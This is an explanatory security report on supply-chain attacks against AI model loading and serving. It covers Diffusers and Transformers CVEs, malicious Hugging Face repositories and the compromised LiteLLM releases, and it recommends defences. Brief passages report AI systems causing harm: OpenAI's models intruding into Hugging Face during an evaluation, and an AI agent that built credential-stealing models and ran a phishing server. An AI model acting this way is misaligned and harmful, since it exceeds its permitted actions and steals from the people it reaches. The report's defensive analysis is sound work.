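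Diffusers loads a model in two phases. In the first, it downloads the repository and checks for custom code. If it finds any and the user hasn't given permission, it stops with an error that suggests inspecting the file. In the second phase, it reads the downloaded files again, works out which Python code should assemble the model, and runs that code. The vulnerable versions didn't repeat the check in the second phase, so an attacker only had to supply code that the first phase missed but the second phase loaded.

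CVE-2026-44827 came from a mismatch in file names. When the user hadn't asked for custom code, Diffusers used `None`, Python's value for "nothing". As Debian's *CVE-2026-44827* explains, the second phase turned this value into text and looked for a file called `None.py`. The first phase never looked for that file, so a repository containing one passed the check. The attacker could make the file return a normal, working model, and the user would notice nothing wrong.

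CVE-2026-45804 was a race. Diffusers fetched the configuration in one request, checked it, and then fetched everything else in a second request. Unless the user had pinned a version, each request took whatever was newest at that moment. An attacker who changed the repository between the two could get code past the check. Zaban and Shani measured the gap at about 0.3 seconds, which is too short to hit any particular user, but an attacker who controlled a popular model could keep trying. If a model had 100,000 new downloads a day, spread evenly, each attempt would catch on average

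100,000 × 0.3 / 86,400 ≈ 0.35 users,

since a day has 86,400 seconds. Three attempts would probably be enough to catch someone. Pinning the model to a commit hash defeats this attack, because both requests then fetch the same files.

The third number, CVE-2026-44513, covers three related flaws reported by a GitHub user called Vancir. In two of them, someone loaded a model from one place and named a second repository as the source of the assembly code. Diffusers either checked the wrong repository's list of files or didn't check at all. The remaining flaw affected people who loaded a model from a folder on their own computer. Diffusers had nothing to download, so it skipped the first phase, which included the check.

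This last flaw affected companies that followed the sensible practice of downloading a model, scanning it and then loading the local copy, because doing so turned off the safeguard in the vulnerable versions. Version 0.38.0 moved the check to the point where the library loads the code, so it now applies however the files were obtained.

Zaban and Shani also found a race condition in Transformers that affects users who have given permission to run custom code. In some cases the library records which version of the repository it is loading but doesn't specify that version when it fetches the Python files, so a user could read and approve the code, then run a newer version. Transformers prints a warning when this happens but runs the code anyway. Hugging Face has acknowledged the problem.

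### Similar flaws in other libraries

In June 2026, the security company Pluto Security disclosed a flaw that is closer to the furniture company's situation, because it affected Transformers with `trust_remote_code` off. Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in HuggingFace Transformers via Config Injection* traces the flaw to three decisions that each looked harmless. Transformers copied every field in a model's configuration file into its internal settings. One of those settings determined which code Transformers used for attention, a central step in a language model's calculation. If the setting's value looked like the name of a Hugging Face repository, Transformers downloaded that repository and ran the Python code inside, so an attacker could run a program by adding a single line to the configuration, which is a text file.

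The attack worked only if the user had also installed an optional package called `kernels`. Pluto Security counted about 232 million downloads of vulnerable Transformers versions in the six months before the fix, but only about 1.7 million downloads of `kernels`, or 0.7% as many. Automated systems download the same package repeatedly, so neither figure gives the number of people at risk, though the smaller one is probably the better guide. Pluto Security argues that this requirement concentrated the risk, because `kernels` is common on the powerful servers that hold valuable passwords and data.

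Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, found the same kind of problem in three libraries for more specialised models: NVIDIA's NeMo, Salesforce's Uni2TS, and FlexTok, from Apple and a Swiss university. All three read a model's metadata and pass it to Hydra, a configuration tool maintained by Meta. Hydra has a function that builds an object from the name of its class. The libraries' developers seem to have overlooked that this function also accepts the name of any Python function, including ones that run commands. Uni2TS and FlexTok load weights only from safetensors files, but this did not prevent the attack.

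Hydra's developers responded with a list of forbidden names, which Unit 42 easily evaded because Python often offers several names for the same function. NVIDIA's engineers made a stronger repair to NeMo, which now looks up each name and checks that the result belongs to an approved library. Scanners that forbid known functions differ in the same way from loaders that permit only a short list. Unit 42 had found no attacks using these flaws by December 2025, but it had counted more than 100 Python libraries used by models on Hugging Face, and almost 50 of them used Hydra in some way.

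PyTorch's weights-only loader, which is meant to open pickle files safely, also had a serious flaw. In April 2025 its developers disclosed CVE-2025-32434, which let a specially made file run any code even in weights-only mode. PyTorch 2.6 fixed it.

| Library | CVE number | What users relied on | Fixed in | Severity (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusers | CVE-2026-44827 | `trust_remote_code` off | 0.38.0 | 8.8 |
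| Diffusers | CVE-2026-45804 | `trust_remote_code` off | 0.38.0 | 7.5 |
| Diffusers | CVE-2026-44513 | `trust_remote_code` off | 0.38.0 | 8.8 |
| Transformers | CVE-2026-4372 | `trust_remote_code` off | 5.3.0 | 7.8 |
| NeMo | CVE-2025-23304 | Restricted loading of weights | 2.3.2 | "High" |
| Uni2TS | CVE-2026-22584 | Safetensors weights | Update of 31 July 2025 | "High" |
| FlexTok | None reported | Safetensors weights | Update of June 2025 | None reported |
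| PyTorch | CVE-2025-32434 | Weights-only loader | 2.6 | 9.8 |

Hugging Face itself was breached through a related weakness in July 2026. According to Zaban and Shani, a malicious dataset ran code on one of its data-processing machines, and the intruder then collected passwords and entered several internal systems. OpenAI later said that its own models had carried out the intrusion during an evaluation for which it had reduced their safeguards. Hugging Face found no sign that anyone had altered its public models.

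Pluto Security concludes that users should treat loading any model as running code, regardless of which safety settings are on. That is a reasonable rule for a company that keeps passwords on the same machine. The settings are still worth using because each of these flaws had a fix, and an attacker now has to find a new one.

### Following one flaw through a dependency scan

Suppose the furniture company's server has Transformers 4.57.3, one of the six most downloaded versions ever. A dependency scan should alert the company to CVE-2026-4372, but it will still have more work to do after that.

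**Inventory.** The best source for the list of installed packages is the serving image, which contains the operating system and all the libraries and programs that the server runs. The company's project file might list only Transformers, but Pluto Security reports that Hugging Face's standard recipes for building images also install `kernels`. A scan of that project file would find the flawed library but miss the package that makes the flaw exploitable.

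The CVE record, which the vulnerability database GCVE (2026) republishes, marks every version before 5.3.0 as affected, so the scanner flags 4.57.3. It would also flag version 4.40, but Pluto Security found that the dangerous code first appeared in 4.56.0, so that match would be a false alarm.

Records can also lead a scanner to miss a vulnerable version. OSV's *CVE-2026-44513* (2026), which covers the third Diffusers CVE, gives a range that ends at the fix in 0.38.0, but its list of individual versions stops at 0.16.0. A scanner that used only the list would pass version 0.37.0, which is vulnerable. The record also identifies the software by its source code repository, not its PyPI package name, so a scanner that works from package names would have to follow the record's alias to a separate entry for Python packages.

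The Transformers flaw has a severity score of 7.8 out of 10, while CVE-2026-44513 in Diffusers has 8.8, although both let a stranger's model take over the user's account. The scores differ because of one entry in the scoring formula. The organisation that scored the Transformers flaw classed the attack as local because the victim has to load a file, while GitHub classed the Diffusers attack as coming over the network because the file comes from the internet. Pluto Security had proposed 9.6 for the Transformers flaw. A team that fixed only flaws scoring above 8 and postponed the rest would postpone the Transformers flaw because of this difference in judgment.

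The company next checks whether an attacker could reach the flawed code. An attacker can exploit CVE-2026-4372 only if `kernels` is installed and someone loads a configuration file that the attacker wrote. If the server loads only one model, at a pinned commit that an engineer has already reviewed, an attacker cannot change that file. An employee who tries new models on a laptop every week is at much greater risk, so the company should probably scan the laptop before the server, even though companies usually scan servers first.

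The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) reviewed the flaw on 26 May 2026 and recorded its exploitation status as "none". This is weak evidence that attackers had not used the flaw, because the attack prints no warning and the model loads normally, so victims might not know they had anything to report.

The company should upgrade from 4.57.3 to 5.3.0 and retest the model, because major version upgrades often break things. Siddiq and colleagues found many complaints from developers about models that stopped working because they expected a different version of the library. The company should build a new image, scan it, and run a set of old customer emails through the model to compare the replies. If the upgrade has to wait, removing `kernels` blocks the attack. The company should also search its stored configuration files for `_attn_implementation_internal`, the field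 that the attack uses. If a downloaded file contains it, the attacker's code may have run already, and the company should replace every password on that machine.

Even a perfect scanner would have found this flaw late, because Hugging Face released the fix on 4 March but nobody published the CVE record until 24 May, 81 days later. MITRE's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026) shows that the CVE number had existed since 18 March. Between the fix and the record, the only public notice was part of one line in the release notes, which mentioned "a security vulnerability" among several routine repairs. The delay for the Diffusers race was similar. Zaban and Shani date its publication to 20 May, but the CVE record that GCVE carries has a publication date of 15 July, 76 days after the fix. A company that installed new versions every month would have had both fixes before its scanner reported the flaws.

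Many users didn't upgrade even then. Almost three months after the Transformers fix, vulnerable versions still made up about 23% of weekly installations.

### Indirect dependencies and copied code

The Diffusers flaws could affect the furniture company even though it doesn't generate images, because a vendor's product may include the library without advertising it. Red Hat, which sells Linux and related software to businesses, opened *Bug 2477491 (CVE-2026-44827)* (2026) to track the first Diffusers flaw on the day the CVE record appeared. For the race condition, GCVE's summary of Red Hat's data lists 17 product entries as fixed, one as still affected and 321 as unaffected. A customer could have been running Diffusers in any of the 18 fixed or affected entries without knowing it. Similarly, people who install NeMo for a speech or language model also get Hydra.

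A scan of the full image catches these cases because it lists every package, regardless of who chose it. But it can't catch vulnerabilities in copied code. Suppose a developer pastes a vulnerable function from an old version of a library into the Python file that accompanies a model. The file has no package name or version number for the scanner to check against its records. The copy also stays vulnerable after the library's developers fix the original.

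Siddiq and colleagues note that a single important release on a model hub can prompt thousands of modified versions from other users, each of which may carry the original's custom code. Static analysis tools can examine that code, but the study's results suggest that a reviewer would spend most of the time on trivial findings. For a single model, reading the Python files is often practical.

Other defences don't require anyone to know about the flaw in advance. Pluto Security recommends loading models in an isolated container with no passwords and no outgoing network access. In *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026), Jeremy Powell, security chief of the software company Sumo Logic, similarly called the defences that matter now "the unglamorous ones", such as controlling what leaves the network and managing passwords properly.

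### Deciding which flaws to fix first

No small company can investigate every match as thoroughly as the example above. GitHub, just one of the organisations that assign CVE numbers, published 7,711 CVE records in a recent 180-day period, according to GCVE, or about 43 a day. Most concern software that a given company doesn't have, but a serving image contains so many packages that a first scan can easily produce a list too long to work through in a week. Security teams therefore sort the list, which they call triage.

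Severity scores describe how bad an attack would be but not how likely it is. Teams can add an estimate from the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which gives the probability that someone will try to exploit a vulnerability in the next 30 days. In September 2026, the estimate for the Transformers flaw was 0.48%, and about 60% of all scored vulnerabilities had higher estimates. The estimate for the Diffusers race condition was 0.37% in October, although CISA had noted that a working demonstration was public.

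If a company had 200 unfixed flaws with the same estimate as the Transformers one, it could expect attackers to try about one of them in a month:

200 × 0.0048 ≈ 1.

That is a good argument against stopping all other work to fix 200 flaws at once. But the estimate covers attempts against anyone in the world and doesn't account for what a particular company does. A business that never loads outside models faces almost no risk from the Transformers flaw, but the furniture company loads them regularly, so it should rank the flaw higher than 0.48% would suggest.

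A workable order is to first fix the flaws that attackers are already using and can reach, then those that a stranger's model could trigger, at least on machines where people load such models. Everything else can wait for the monthly upgrade.

### Whether a model can have a CVE number

All the CVE numbers in this section refer to flaws in libraries. An attacker needed a malicious model to exploit each flaw, but the flaw was in the software that loaded the model, and a new version of that software fixed it.

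The CVE Program's rules let an authority assign a CVE ID to a tampered model, so a popular model could qualify if an attacker broke into its developer's account and replaced it. A model that an attacker built from scratch would probably count as general-purpose malicious code, which the rules exclude. Flawed Python files in an honest developer's repository look like the easiest case for an ID, since they are ordinary software containing a mistake.

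A vulnerability identifier would be less useful for a model than for a library. Scanners need a name and a range of versions, but models on a hub usually have commit hashes instead of version numbers. A record could list the affected commits, as OSV already does for source code, but it wouldn't match copies and modified versions that other people published under their own names, even if they contained the same flaw. Flaws in the weights are even harder to address because there may be no corrected version to recommend.

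Siddiq and colleagues propose that the hubs show warnings about vulnerable code and a summary of the risks when a user loads a model. The warnings could reach users faster than a CVE record, and a hub could look for the same file in every repository it hosts. But this would depend on each hub being willing to do the work, and four of the five platforms in the study had no documented scanning.

### An AI agent's credential-stealing models

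In November 2026 JFrog found models on Hugging Face whose custom code was malicious from the start, so no CVE record could have helped. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes JFrog's report in detail.

On 24 November a new account published what looked like a small version of Llama, Meta's open-weight model. The repository held no real weights. Its configuration file directed Transformers to the attacker's Python files, which ran if the user had turned on `trust_remote_code`. This code collected passwords and access keys from the computer's settings, along with details of its hardware and network. The attacker also put the same code in two pickle files, in case the victim loaded those instead.

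The program uploaded the stolen data to the attacker's repository on Hugging Face, using the hub's normal upload service. A company that let its model server contact only Hugging Face would not have stopped the upload.

JFrog's researchers concluded with high confidence that an AI agent had built, uploaded and tested the models. The agent, called ARTEX, is designed to attack computer systems and was running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Fourteen seconds after the first upload, it tested the model on its own machine, and the program published the agent's own OpenAI key, database password and list of tasks. JFrog could see from these that the agent was also running a phishing server. Nobody has identified the person directing the agent.

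Five hours later the same account, under a new name, published a second model with no weights files. Pickle scanners had nothing to inspect, and Hugging Face showed no warning. This version searched for folders and database settings that appeared to belong to one particular model-serving system, so the attacker may have had a specific target. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign that the program had run on a real victim's computer.

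A dependency scanner would have passed a server that loaded either model. Every library on the server could have been genuine and up to date, because the attack used `trust_remote_code` as its developers intended. JFrog published two detection rules that companies can run over their stored models, but these match this attacker's files and might miss another attacker's.

Even without tools, a buyer could have noticed that the first model had no obvious reason to need custom code, since it was presented as a version of Llama and Transformers already includes the code for Llama. The furniture company can refuse any model that requires `trust_remote_code` without a good explanation. It can also let its servers download from Hugging Face while blocking uploads, which would have kept the stolen passwords from leaving by that route.

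## Malicious releases of a dependency: LiteLLM in March and October 2026

The models that ARTEX uploaded could harm only people who chose to load them. In March and October 2026, attackers reached far more machines by putting password-stealing code into new versions of LiteLLM, a genuine package that many companies already used. The victims had only installed the newest version of a tool they trusted.

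### Why a gateway attracts attackers

LiteLLM is an open-source gateway, a program that passes requests from a company's software to AI models. Vendors expect requests in different formats, but with LiteLLM developers write every request in OpenAI's format, and the gateway translates it for any of more than 100 models. According to the LiteLLM documentation, it can also switch to another model if the first one fails. Some developers use LiteLLM as a library inside their own program, and others run it as a proxy server that a whole company shares.

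Suppose the furniture company answers most emails with its own open-weight model but sends difficult complaints to hosted models from two vendors. The gateway needs an access key for each vendor, and anyone who has a key can use that vendor's models at the company's expense. The proxy server keeps all these keys in one database, so a thief who breaks into the server gets every key at once (Park, 2026, *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격*). When someone runs models on a stolen account and the owner is billed, security researchers call it "LLMjacking".

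Some gateways are easy to break into directly. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) describes a scan of roughly 3,000 LiteLLM servers on the open internet, nearly 1 in 10 of which accepted a default master key or required no key. An attacker would have to break into those servers one at a time, but a malicious release spreads by itself because people and automated systems install LiteLLM about 15 to 20 million times a week, according to PyPI's *Incident Report*.

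### March: a stolen publishing token

The March attack began with Trivy, a tool that scans software for known vulnerabilities. According to BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM*, a hacking group called TeamPCP published a malicious version of Trivy on 19 March. LiteLLM's developers ran Trivy in their build pipeline, the automated process that tests the code and publishes each release.

Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, blame three weaknesses in that pipeline. The developers hadn't pinned Trivy to a version, so the pipeline fetched the malicious one. All the steps ran in one shared environment. That environment also held permanent passwords for publishing releases, including a PyPI token, which Trivy could read although it didn't need it. A security scanner is also outside software and should run without access to passwords it doesn't use.

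On 24 March the attackers used the token to upload two malicious versions to PyPI without going through the pipeline. Version 1.82.7 appeared at 10:39 UTC. Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon* puts version 1.82.8 at 10:52.

The second version, 1.82.8, was more dangerous. The malicious code in 1.82.7 ran only if a program imported the infected part of LiteLLM (Willison, 2026, *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8*). Version 1.82.8 added a `.pth` file. Python reads such files whenever it starts and runs any line in them that begins with `import`, so the malicious code ran even in programs that did not use LiteLLM.

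According to the official advisory, which Schaumann (2026) reproduces in *backdoor in litellm version 1.82.7*, the code collected login keys for other servers, cloud and database passwords, command histories and cryptocurrency wallet keys. It sent everything to `models.litellm.cloud`, an address that doesn't belong to the project. It also installed a background service named "System Telemetry Service", which contacted another server for instructions and would have kept running after the package was deleted.

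A mistake by the attackers helped expose them. Trend Micro's *Your AI stack just handed over your root keys* describes how their code started new processes, each of which started more, until the machine crashed. According to Integrity360's timeline, researchers at the company FutureSearch traced a crash to LiteLLM at 11:48. At 12:44 the attackers flooded the public discussion of the problem with spam and used a maintainer's account to close it as "not planned".

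PyPI received its first report 1 hour 19 minutes after the first upload and quarantined the package, which blocks new downloads, 1 hour 12 minutes after that. It gives the total exposure as 2 hours 32 minutes. In that time people and automated systems downloaded the malicious versions over 119,000 times. Dividing by the 152 minutes of exposure gives

119,000 / 152 ≈ 780 downloads a minute.

PyPI's staff compared this with LiteLLM's usual rate of about 1,700 installs a minute and concluded that 40 to 50% of installs were taking whatever version was newest. The estimate assumes the install rate that morning was close to the weekly average.

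LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives a much shorter exposure of about 40 minutes. That would mean PyPI blocked the package at around 11:19, before FutureSearch found the problem or anyone had reported it to PyPI, so PyPI's figure is more believable. In the same notice, LiteLLM asks anyone who installed the package between 10:39 and 16:00 to check for infection, which is the safer advice.

The March attack didn't affect people who ran LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made package of the gateway and everything it needs. The developers had pinned the dependencies inside the image, so building it didn't fetch the malicious versions.

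The damage took months to become visible. In August, *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported that the malicious releases may have exposed credentials from more than 2,500 organisations, and TechRadar's *Massive supply-chain attack* reported that terabytes of victims' data had leaked online. PyPI warns that attackers also search developers' machines for publishing tokens, which they use to infect more packages. The malicious Trivy release had already led to malicious versions of a second package, `telnyx`, which stayed on PyPI for 3 hours 42 minutes.

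### October: the project's own release process

After the March attack, LiteLLM's developers rebuilt their pipeline. They separated testing from publishing, replaced the permanent PyPI token with short-lived ones, and began signing their Docker images. These changes would have made that attack much harder to repeat, but the next attacker exploited a different mistake.

*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the October attack to 27 May, when someone at LiteLLM published a settings file on GitHub. The file contained the master key to an internal tool for running AI agents. The developers noticed quickly, removed the file and listed the key for revocation, but nobody revoked it.

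On 10 October an attacker used the key to enter the tool and found a GitHub token there. The token belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation, so it gave control of every repository. GitHub issues such tokens after a two-factor login, so the attacker never had to pass one. The attacker used the token to run programs inside LiteLLM's repositories, and these programs collected more secrets, including tokens from two engineers.

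The attacker then tried to change the release process to fetch its source code from a repository they controlled. The change needed approval, which the attacker couldn't get, so they used the owner's token to turn off the approval rule.

The remaining safeguard was that a release normally needed approval from a special account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. Earlier that week, the developers had relaxed this rule so that any two engineers could release a version, which let them publish fixes faster. The attacker started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another. Jensen and Wang note that the owner's token would have allowed the attacker to remove the rule anyway, though doing so would have left more traces.

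LiteLLM's release process then built version 1.107.0 from the attacker's code, signed it, and published it on PyPI at about 11:40 UTC on 21 October. Docker images followed seven minutes later. The developers learned of the attack shortly before 13:00. PyPI blocked the package at 13:23, 1 hour 43 minutes after publication, but the developers had to wake the people who could remove the Docker images, and the last image remained available until 14:20.

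This time, users of the official Docker image were at risk. The infected image carried the tags `latest` and `main-stable`, among others. A tag is a label that the publisher can move from one image to another, so a server that fetched `main-stable` during those two and a half hours got the malicious image.

*Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise* (Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the code again ran whenever Python started. Singh (2026), in *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*, analyzed the package and found two programs. One stole passwords and keys, including the vendor keys in the gateway's database, which made it better suited to LiteLLM than a general password stealer. The other contacted the attacker's server every hour and ran any code it found there.

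Wiz, a cloud security company, counted about 49,000 downloads of the malicious version. Park cautions that this is not the number of infected machines, because it includes copies made by other download sites and automated build systems. The count also comes from PyPI statistics, so it leaves out the Docker images.

The attacker began using the stolen passwords the same day. Martin (2026) reports in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* that within about four and a half hours of the upload, someone was trying stolen Amazon cloud accounts to see which AI models the accounts could run. No organisation had publicly confirmed a breach when the article appeared on 26 October, but this is little reassurance because the consequences of the March attack took a long time to emerge.

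### When the warnings came

In March, the PyPI advisory appeared at 16:15, which was 5 hours 36 minutes after the first upload and about three hours after the quarantine. A dependency scanner that relied on it would have reported nothing throughout the exposure.

| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| First malicious version on PyPI (UTC) | 10:39 | 11:40 |
| First known alarm | 11:48 | Shortly before 13:00 |
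| PyPI blocks downloads | About 13:11 | 13:23 |
| Public notice | Advisory at 16:15 | Socket's warning at 13:41 |
| Last Docker image removed | Not affected | 14:20 |
| Downloads from PyPI | Over 119,000 | About 49,000 |

In October, a warning might have helped people who read it promptly. Socket's *LiteLLM PyPI Package and Docker Images Compromised* (2026) has a listed publication time of 13:41. PyPI had blocked the package 18 minutes earlier, but the infected image stayed on Docker Hub, the main public site for Docker images, for another 39 minutes.

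Late advisories still help companies find machines that installed a malicious version before anyone knew about it. The March record lists versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 as affected, and the furniture company would need to look for them in old build records as well as on its current server. A temporary build machine might have installed 1.82.8 at noon, had its passwords stolen, and been deleted before the advisory came out. For this reason, LiteLLM's notice includes user-written scripts that search old build logs.

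### Lock files with hashes

A lock file keeps out most malicious releases by pinning every package, including indirect dependencies. A proper lock file also records a hash of each file, and the installer stops if a download doesn't match. PyPI's staff point out that the common command `pip freeze` doesn't produce one, because it records versions without hashes.

If the furniture company had used a lock file to hold LiteLLM at 1.82.6, its server would have kept installing that version throughout the March attack. Some frameworks for building AI agents install LiteLLM as a dependency, and the lock file would fix the version in that case too.

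Neither LiteLLM attack altered a version that was already on PyPI, so pinning the Python package to a version number would have been enough in both cases. Hashes mattered more in the attack on Trivy. BoostSecurity reports that TeamPCP redirected 75 of the 76 version tags of Trivy's GitHub add-on to malicious code. Developers who had pinned the add-on to one of those tags got the malicious version, while those who had pinned it to a commit hash did not. The company should also specify Docker images by digest, Docker's name for the hash, because a tag such as `main-stable` can later point to a different image.

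A lock file offers no protection at the moment the company updates it. If an engineer had refreshed the file at noon on 24 March, it would have recorded the malicious version and its hash, and every later installation would have confirmed that the hash matched. But that moment comes rarely. For a company that updates once every 30 days at a random time, the chance of hitting the March exposure was

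152 minutes / 43,200 minutes ≈ 0.35%.

In March, a company that installed the newest version once a day had about an 11% chance (152 of 1,440 minutes) of installing the malicious release, and one that did so every hour was certain to install it. In October, the chances were about 7% for daily updates and 0.24% for monthly ones.

### Waiting before installing new versions

A company can remove most of the small risk that remains at the time of an update by refusing very new releases. PyPI recommends such a waiting period, which it calls a dependency cooldown. The company sets a length, such as three days, and the installer ignores every version uploaded more recently than that. Uv, a popular installer, already supported cooldowns in March, and the developers of pip, Python's standard installer, planned to add them in April.

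A three-day wait would have prevented installation of both malicious releases from PyPI. In March, the installer would not have considered 1.82.7 until 10:39 on 27 March, more than 69 hours after PyPI had blocked it. The version was no longer on PyPI by then, so the installer would have chosen a safe one. The margin in October was slightly larger. A one-day wait would also have been enough in both cases, but the two extra days allow for attacks that take longer to discover.

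The setting applies only to Python packages, so it wouldn't have stopped a server from fetching the infected Docker image in October. The company needs to enforce the same rule for images on its own, for instance by moving to a new digest only when the image is at least three days old.

Waiting to install a new release gives security researchers time to examine it, so it can help even if every user waits. PyPI works with researchers who regularly scan packages and report malware, and the security company Upwind was the first to report the October release, according to Park. The March attack was discovered when it crashed a user's machine, which would not have happened on the first day if every user had waited three days. A week's wait would fail against code that did nothing suspicious during that week and that nobody spotted by reading it.

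The more serious objection is that waiting also delays security fixes. In April, LiteLLM's developers disclosed CVE-2026-42208, a vulnerability in how the proxy server checks access keys that, under some conditions, let a stranger into the database. Penligent, a security company, says that another company, Sysdig, saw attackers trying to exploit it about 36 hours after the advisory had spread. The LiteLLM developers say they fixed the flaw in a stable release before publishing the advisory, so part of a three-day wait may already have passed by then. If the fix and the advisory had come out together, a company that waited three days would have been open to attack for about the second half of that time.

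PyPI recommends combining the wait with vulnerability scanning and letting security fixes through immediately. Dependabot and Renovate, two tools that propose updates automatically, skip the wait for security updates by default. With pip or uv, an engineer can set the wait to zero for a single installation and specify the version. For CVE-2026-42208, an engineer could have installed LiteLLM 1.83.7 or later as soon as the advisory appeared, while keeping the wait for every other package on the server.

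This answer is convincing as long as engineers rely on an advisory to identify fixes, because an attacker who can publish a release can easily describe it as urgent. The October release, 1.107.0, came in a week when LiteLLM's developers were publishing fixes more often than usual, so a hurried engineer could have mistaken it for one. The furniture company should therefore skip the wait only for a version listed as fixed in an advisory, and check that advisory somewhere other than the package's own page.

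A later change by LiteLLM's developers makes the exception more important for ordinary users. The developers now send fixes for the most severe vulnerabilities to a private registry before making them public, because a public fix can show attackers how to exploit the flaw. The registry's customers get time to test the fix. Everyone else gets the fix and the advisory at the same time as attackers, so they need to install the fix without waiting three days.

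### Inspecting what a new version does

Some security companies scan new packages for suspicious contents as soon as they appear, instead of checking for version numbers already known to be malicious. Sonatype's *Compromised litellm PyPI Package Delivers Multi-Stage Credential Stealer* reports that its automated tools blocked the March versions within seconds of publication. If so, Sonatype's customers were protected more than five hours before the PyPI advisory.

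The malicious files contained many signs that such tools could detect. In the October package, Singh found a 12-byte `.pth` file that only loaded a second file. The second file unpacked hidden text and ran it with `exec`, which malicious pickle files also used. A gateway has no obvious need for a `.pth` file like this or for running hidden text.

However, Sonatype sells the tools it describes, and catching one famous attack doesn't show how often they block harmless packages. Like model file scanners, these tools raise false alarms and can miss code that an attacker has tested against them. They also have 700 to 800 new PyPI projects to check each day. For a company that already has a waiting period, the tools are most useful for checking urgent fixes that it installs without waiting.

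A simpler check is to compare a release with the project's public source code. In October, the malicious files existed only in the published package. Singh compared the source archive on PyPI with LiteLLM's public repository, file by file, and found that the archive didn't match the commit tagged as version 1.107.0. It matched a later commit, apart from five edited files. In one of them, the attacker had added a line that copied a folder named `cook` into the finished package. The archive didn't include the folder, so anyone who read the archive alone would have seen only that line.

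The other four differences were harmless and also appeared in LiteLLM's legitimate releases, so a tool that rejected every mismatch would have rejected the previous release too. Someone has to learn which differences are normal for each project, which is a lot of work for a company with hundreds of dependencies.

### What a valid signature proved

After the March attack, Dholakia and Jaff wrote that they wanted users to be able to "independently verify that a release came from us". They chose Cosign, a tool for signing Docker images. They sign each image with a secret key, and users check the signature with the matching public key. The check fails if anyone has changed the image since it was signed.

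Signing would have helped against an attack like the one in March. Those attackers had a token for uploading to PyPI but never used LiteLLM's build process, so they couldn't have produced its signature. PyPI now offers something similar. It can attach an attestation, a signed statement of which process published the file, to releases made through its trusted publishing system. A release without the usual attestation is suspicious, but users will notice only if they or their tools check for it.

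The malicious image released in October had a valid signature. The attacker gave LiteLLM's release process different source code, and the process signed the result as it signed every release. The attacker didn't forge the signature or steal the signing key. A user who verified the image would have correctly concluded that it came from LiteLLM's release process and hadn't been changed since. The check couldn't establish that LiteLLM's developers had written the code, or that the engineers whose accounts approved the release knew about it. Signatures on model files have the same limit.

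A signed record of where the source code came from might have exposed the switch. LiteLLM's developers had announced in the spring that they were adding build provenance, a record of how a release was made and from what source. Such a record would have helped in October only if it named the repository that the release process actually fetched and users compared that name with the genuine one. A record that named only the release process would have looked normal, because the process was LiteLLM's own.

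The developers replaced their signing key on 23 October. Since 15 November, according to LiteLLM's incident reports, they have used keyless signing, which ties each signature to the identity of the build process and leaves no stored key to steal. Keyless signing wouldn't stop a repeat of the October attack, because an attacker who controls the build process could still use it to sign malicious releases.

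| Defence | March | October | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock file with hashes | Keeps the old version | Keeps the old version; Docker images need a digest | An update during the exposure |
| Three-day wait | Blocks both versions | Blocks the PyPI version; Docker images need their own rule | Delays fixes unless they skip the wait |
| Advisory matching | Reports nothing until 16:15 | Nobody had published a warning before PyPI blocked the package | Comes after the theft |
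| Package analysis | Sonatype reports blocking both versions | The package contained similar warning signs | False alarms and new disguises |
| Signature check | Could have exposed the direct uploads, had LiteLLM been signing | Passes the malicious image | Trusts the release process |

### Limiting what a malicious release can take

Even if the furniture company locks its packages and waits three days, it could still install a malicious version one day. The damage would then depend mostly on what the gateway's server can reach. The gateway needs its vendor keys to send requests, but it has no reason to hold the company's cloud administrator password or an engineer's GitHub token. The company can also set a spending limit on each vendor key so a thief can't run up an unlimited bill.

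Restricting outgoing traffic would probably have helped in both attacks. In March the malicious code sent stolen data to `models.litellm.cloud`, and in October to `litellm.dev`, an address registered eight days earlier to resemble LiteLLM's real one. A gateway needs to contact only the vendors whose models it uses, and perhaps a few internal systems. If the server had refused all other outgoing connections, the code would have found the keys but could not have sent them to those addresses.

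Park advises deleting the malicious files from an infected machine before using pip to install a safe version, because pip is itself a Python program and, in October, starting it ran the malicious code again. The company then has to replace every password and key that the machine could reach within hours, since the October attacker was already trying stolen accounts that afternoon. It also has to confirm that the old keys no longer work. LiteLLM's developers found their exposed key in May and knew that they needed to revoke it, but it still worked in October, which is worth raising with any gateway supplier.

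## Fake and reassigned model names: establishing who made a file

The LiteLLM attackers needed stolen tokens to publish under the project's name. Attackers on a model hub often don't need stolen tokens, because anyone can open an account and give an upload a famous model's name.

In October 2026 Pluto Security reported 31 malicious repositories on Hugging Face, uploaded from seven accounts. The repositories posed as small test versions of Qwen2, an open-weight model from Alibaba. *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026) summarises the findings. The repositories had more than 32,000 downloads in total, and one, `MENXIANGYU/qwen2-tiny`, had 28,412 by 28 October.

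That repository contained no model. It held a script that installed a cryptocurrency miner, which earns money for the attacker on the victim's hardware. The script disguised the miner as a Linux system process, restarted it whenever someone stopped it, and deleted rival miners. Some versions also opened a reverse shell. The code ran only for users who had turned on `trust_remote_code`. Hugging Face's scanners again missed malicious Python code.

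The attacker targeted people who run models on servers with graphics cards, using the serving programs Xinference and GPUStack. Nobody knows how many of them were infected, and Pluto Security warns against treating the download count as the number of victims. The attacker's main wallet had received only about $5,000, which suggests far fewer victims than downloads. The researchers saw nine machines, probably from one cluster, start mining at the same moment and stop about six minutes later, perhaps because an administrator noticed.

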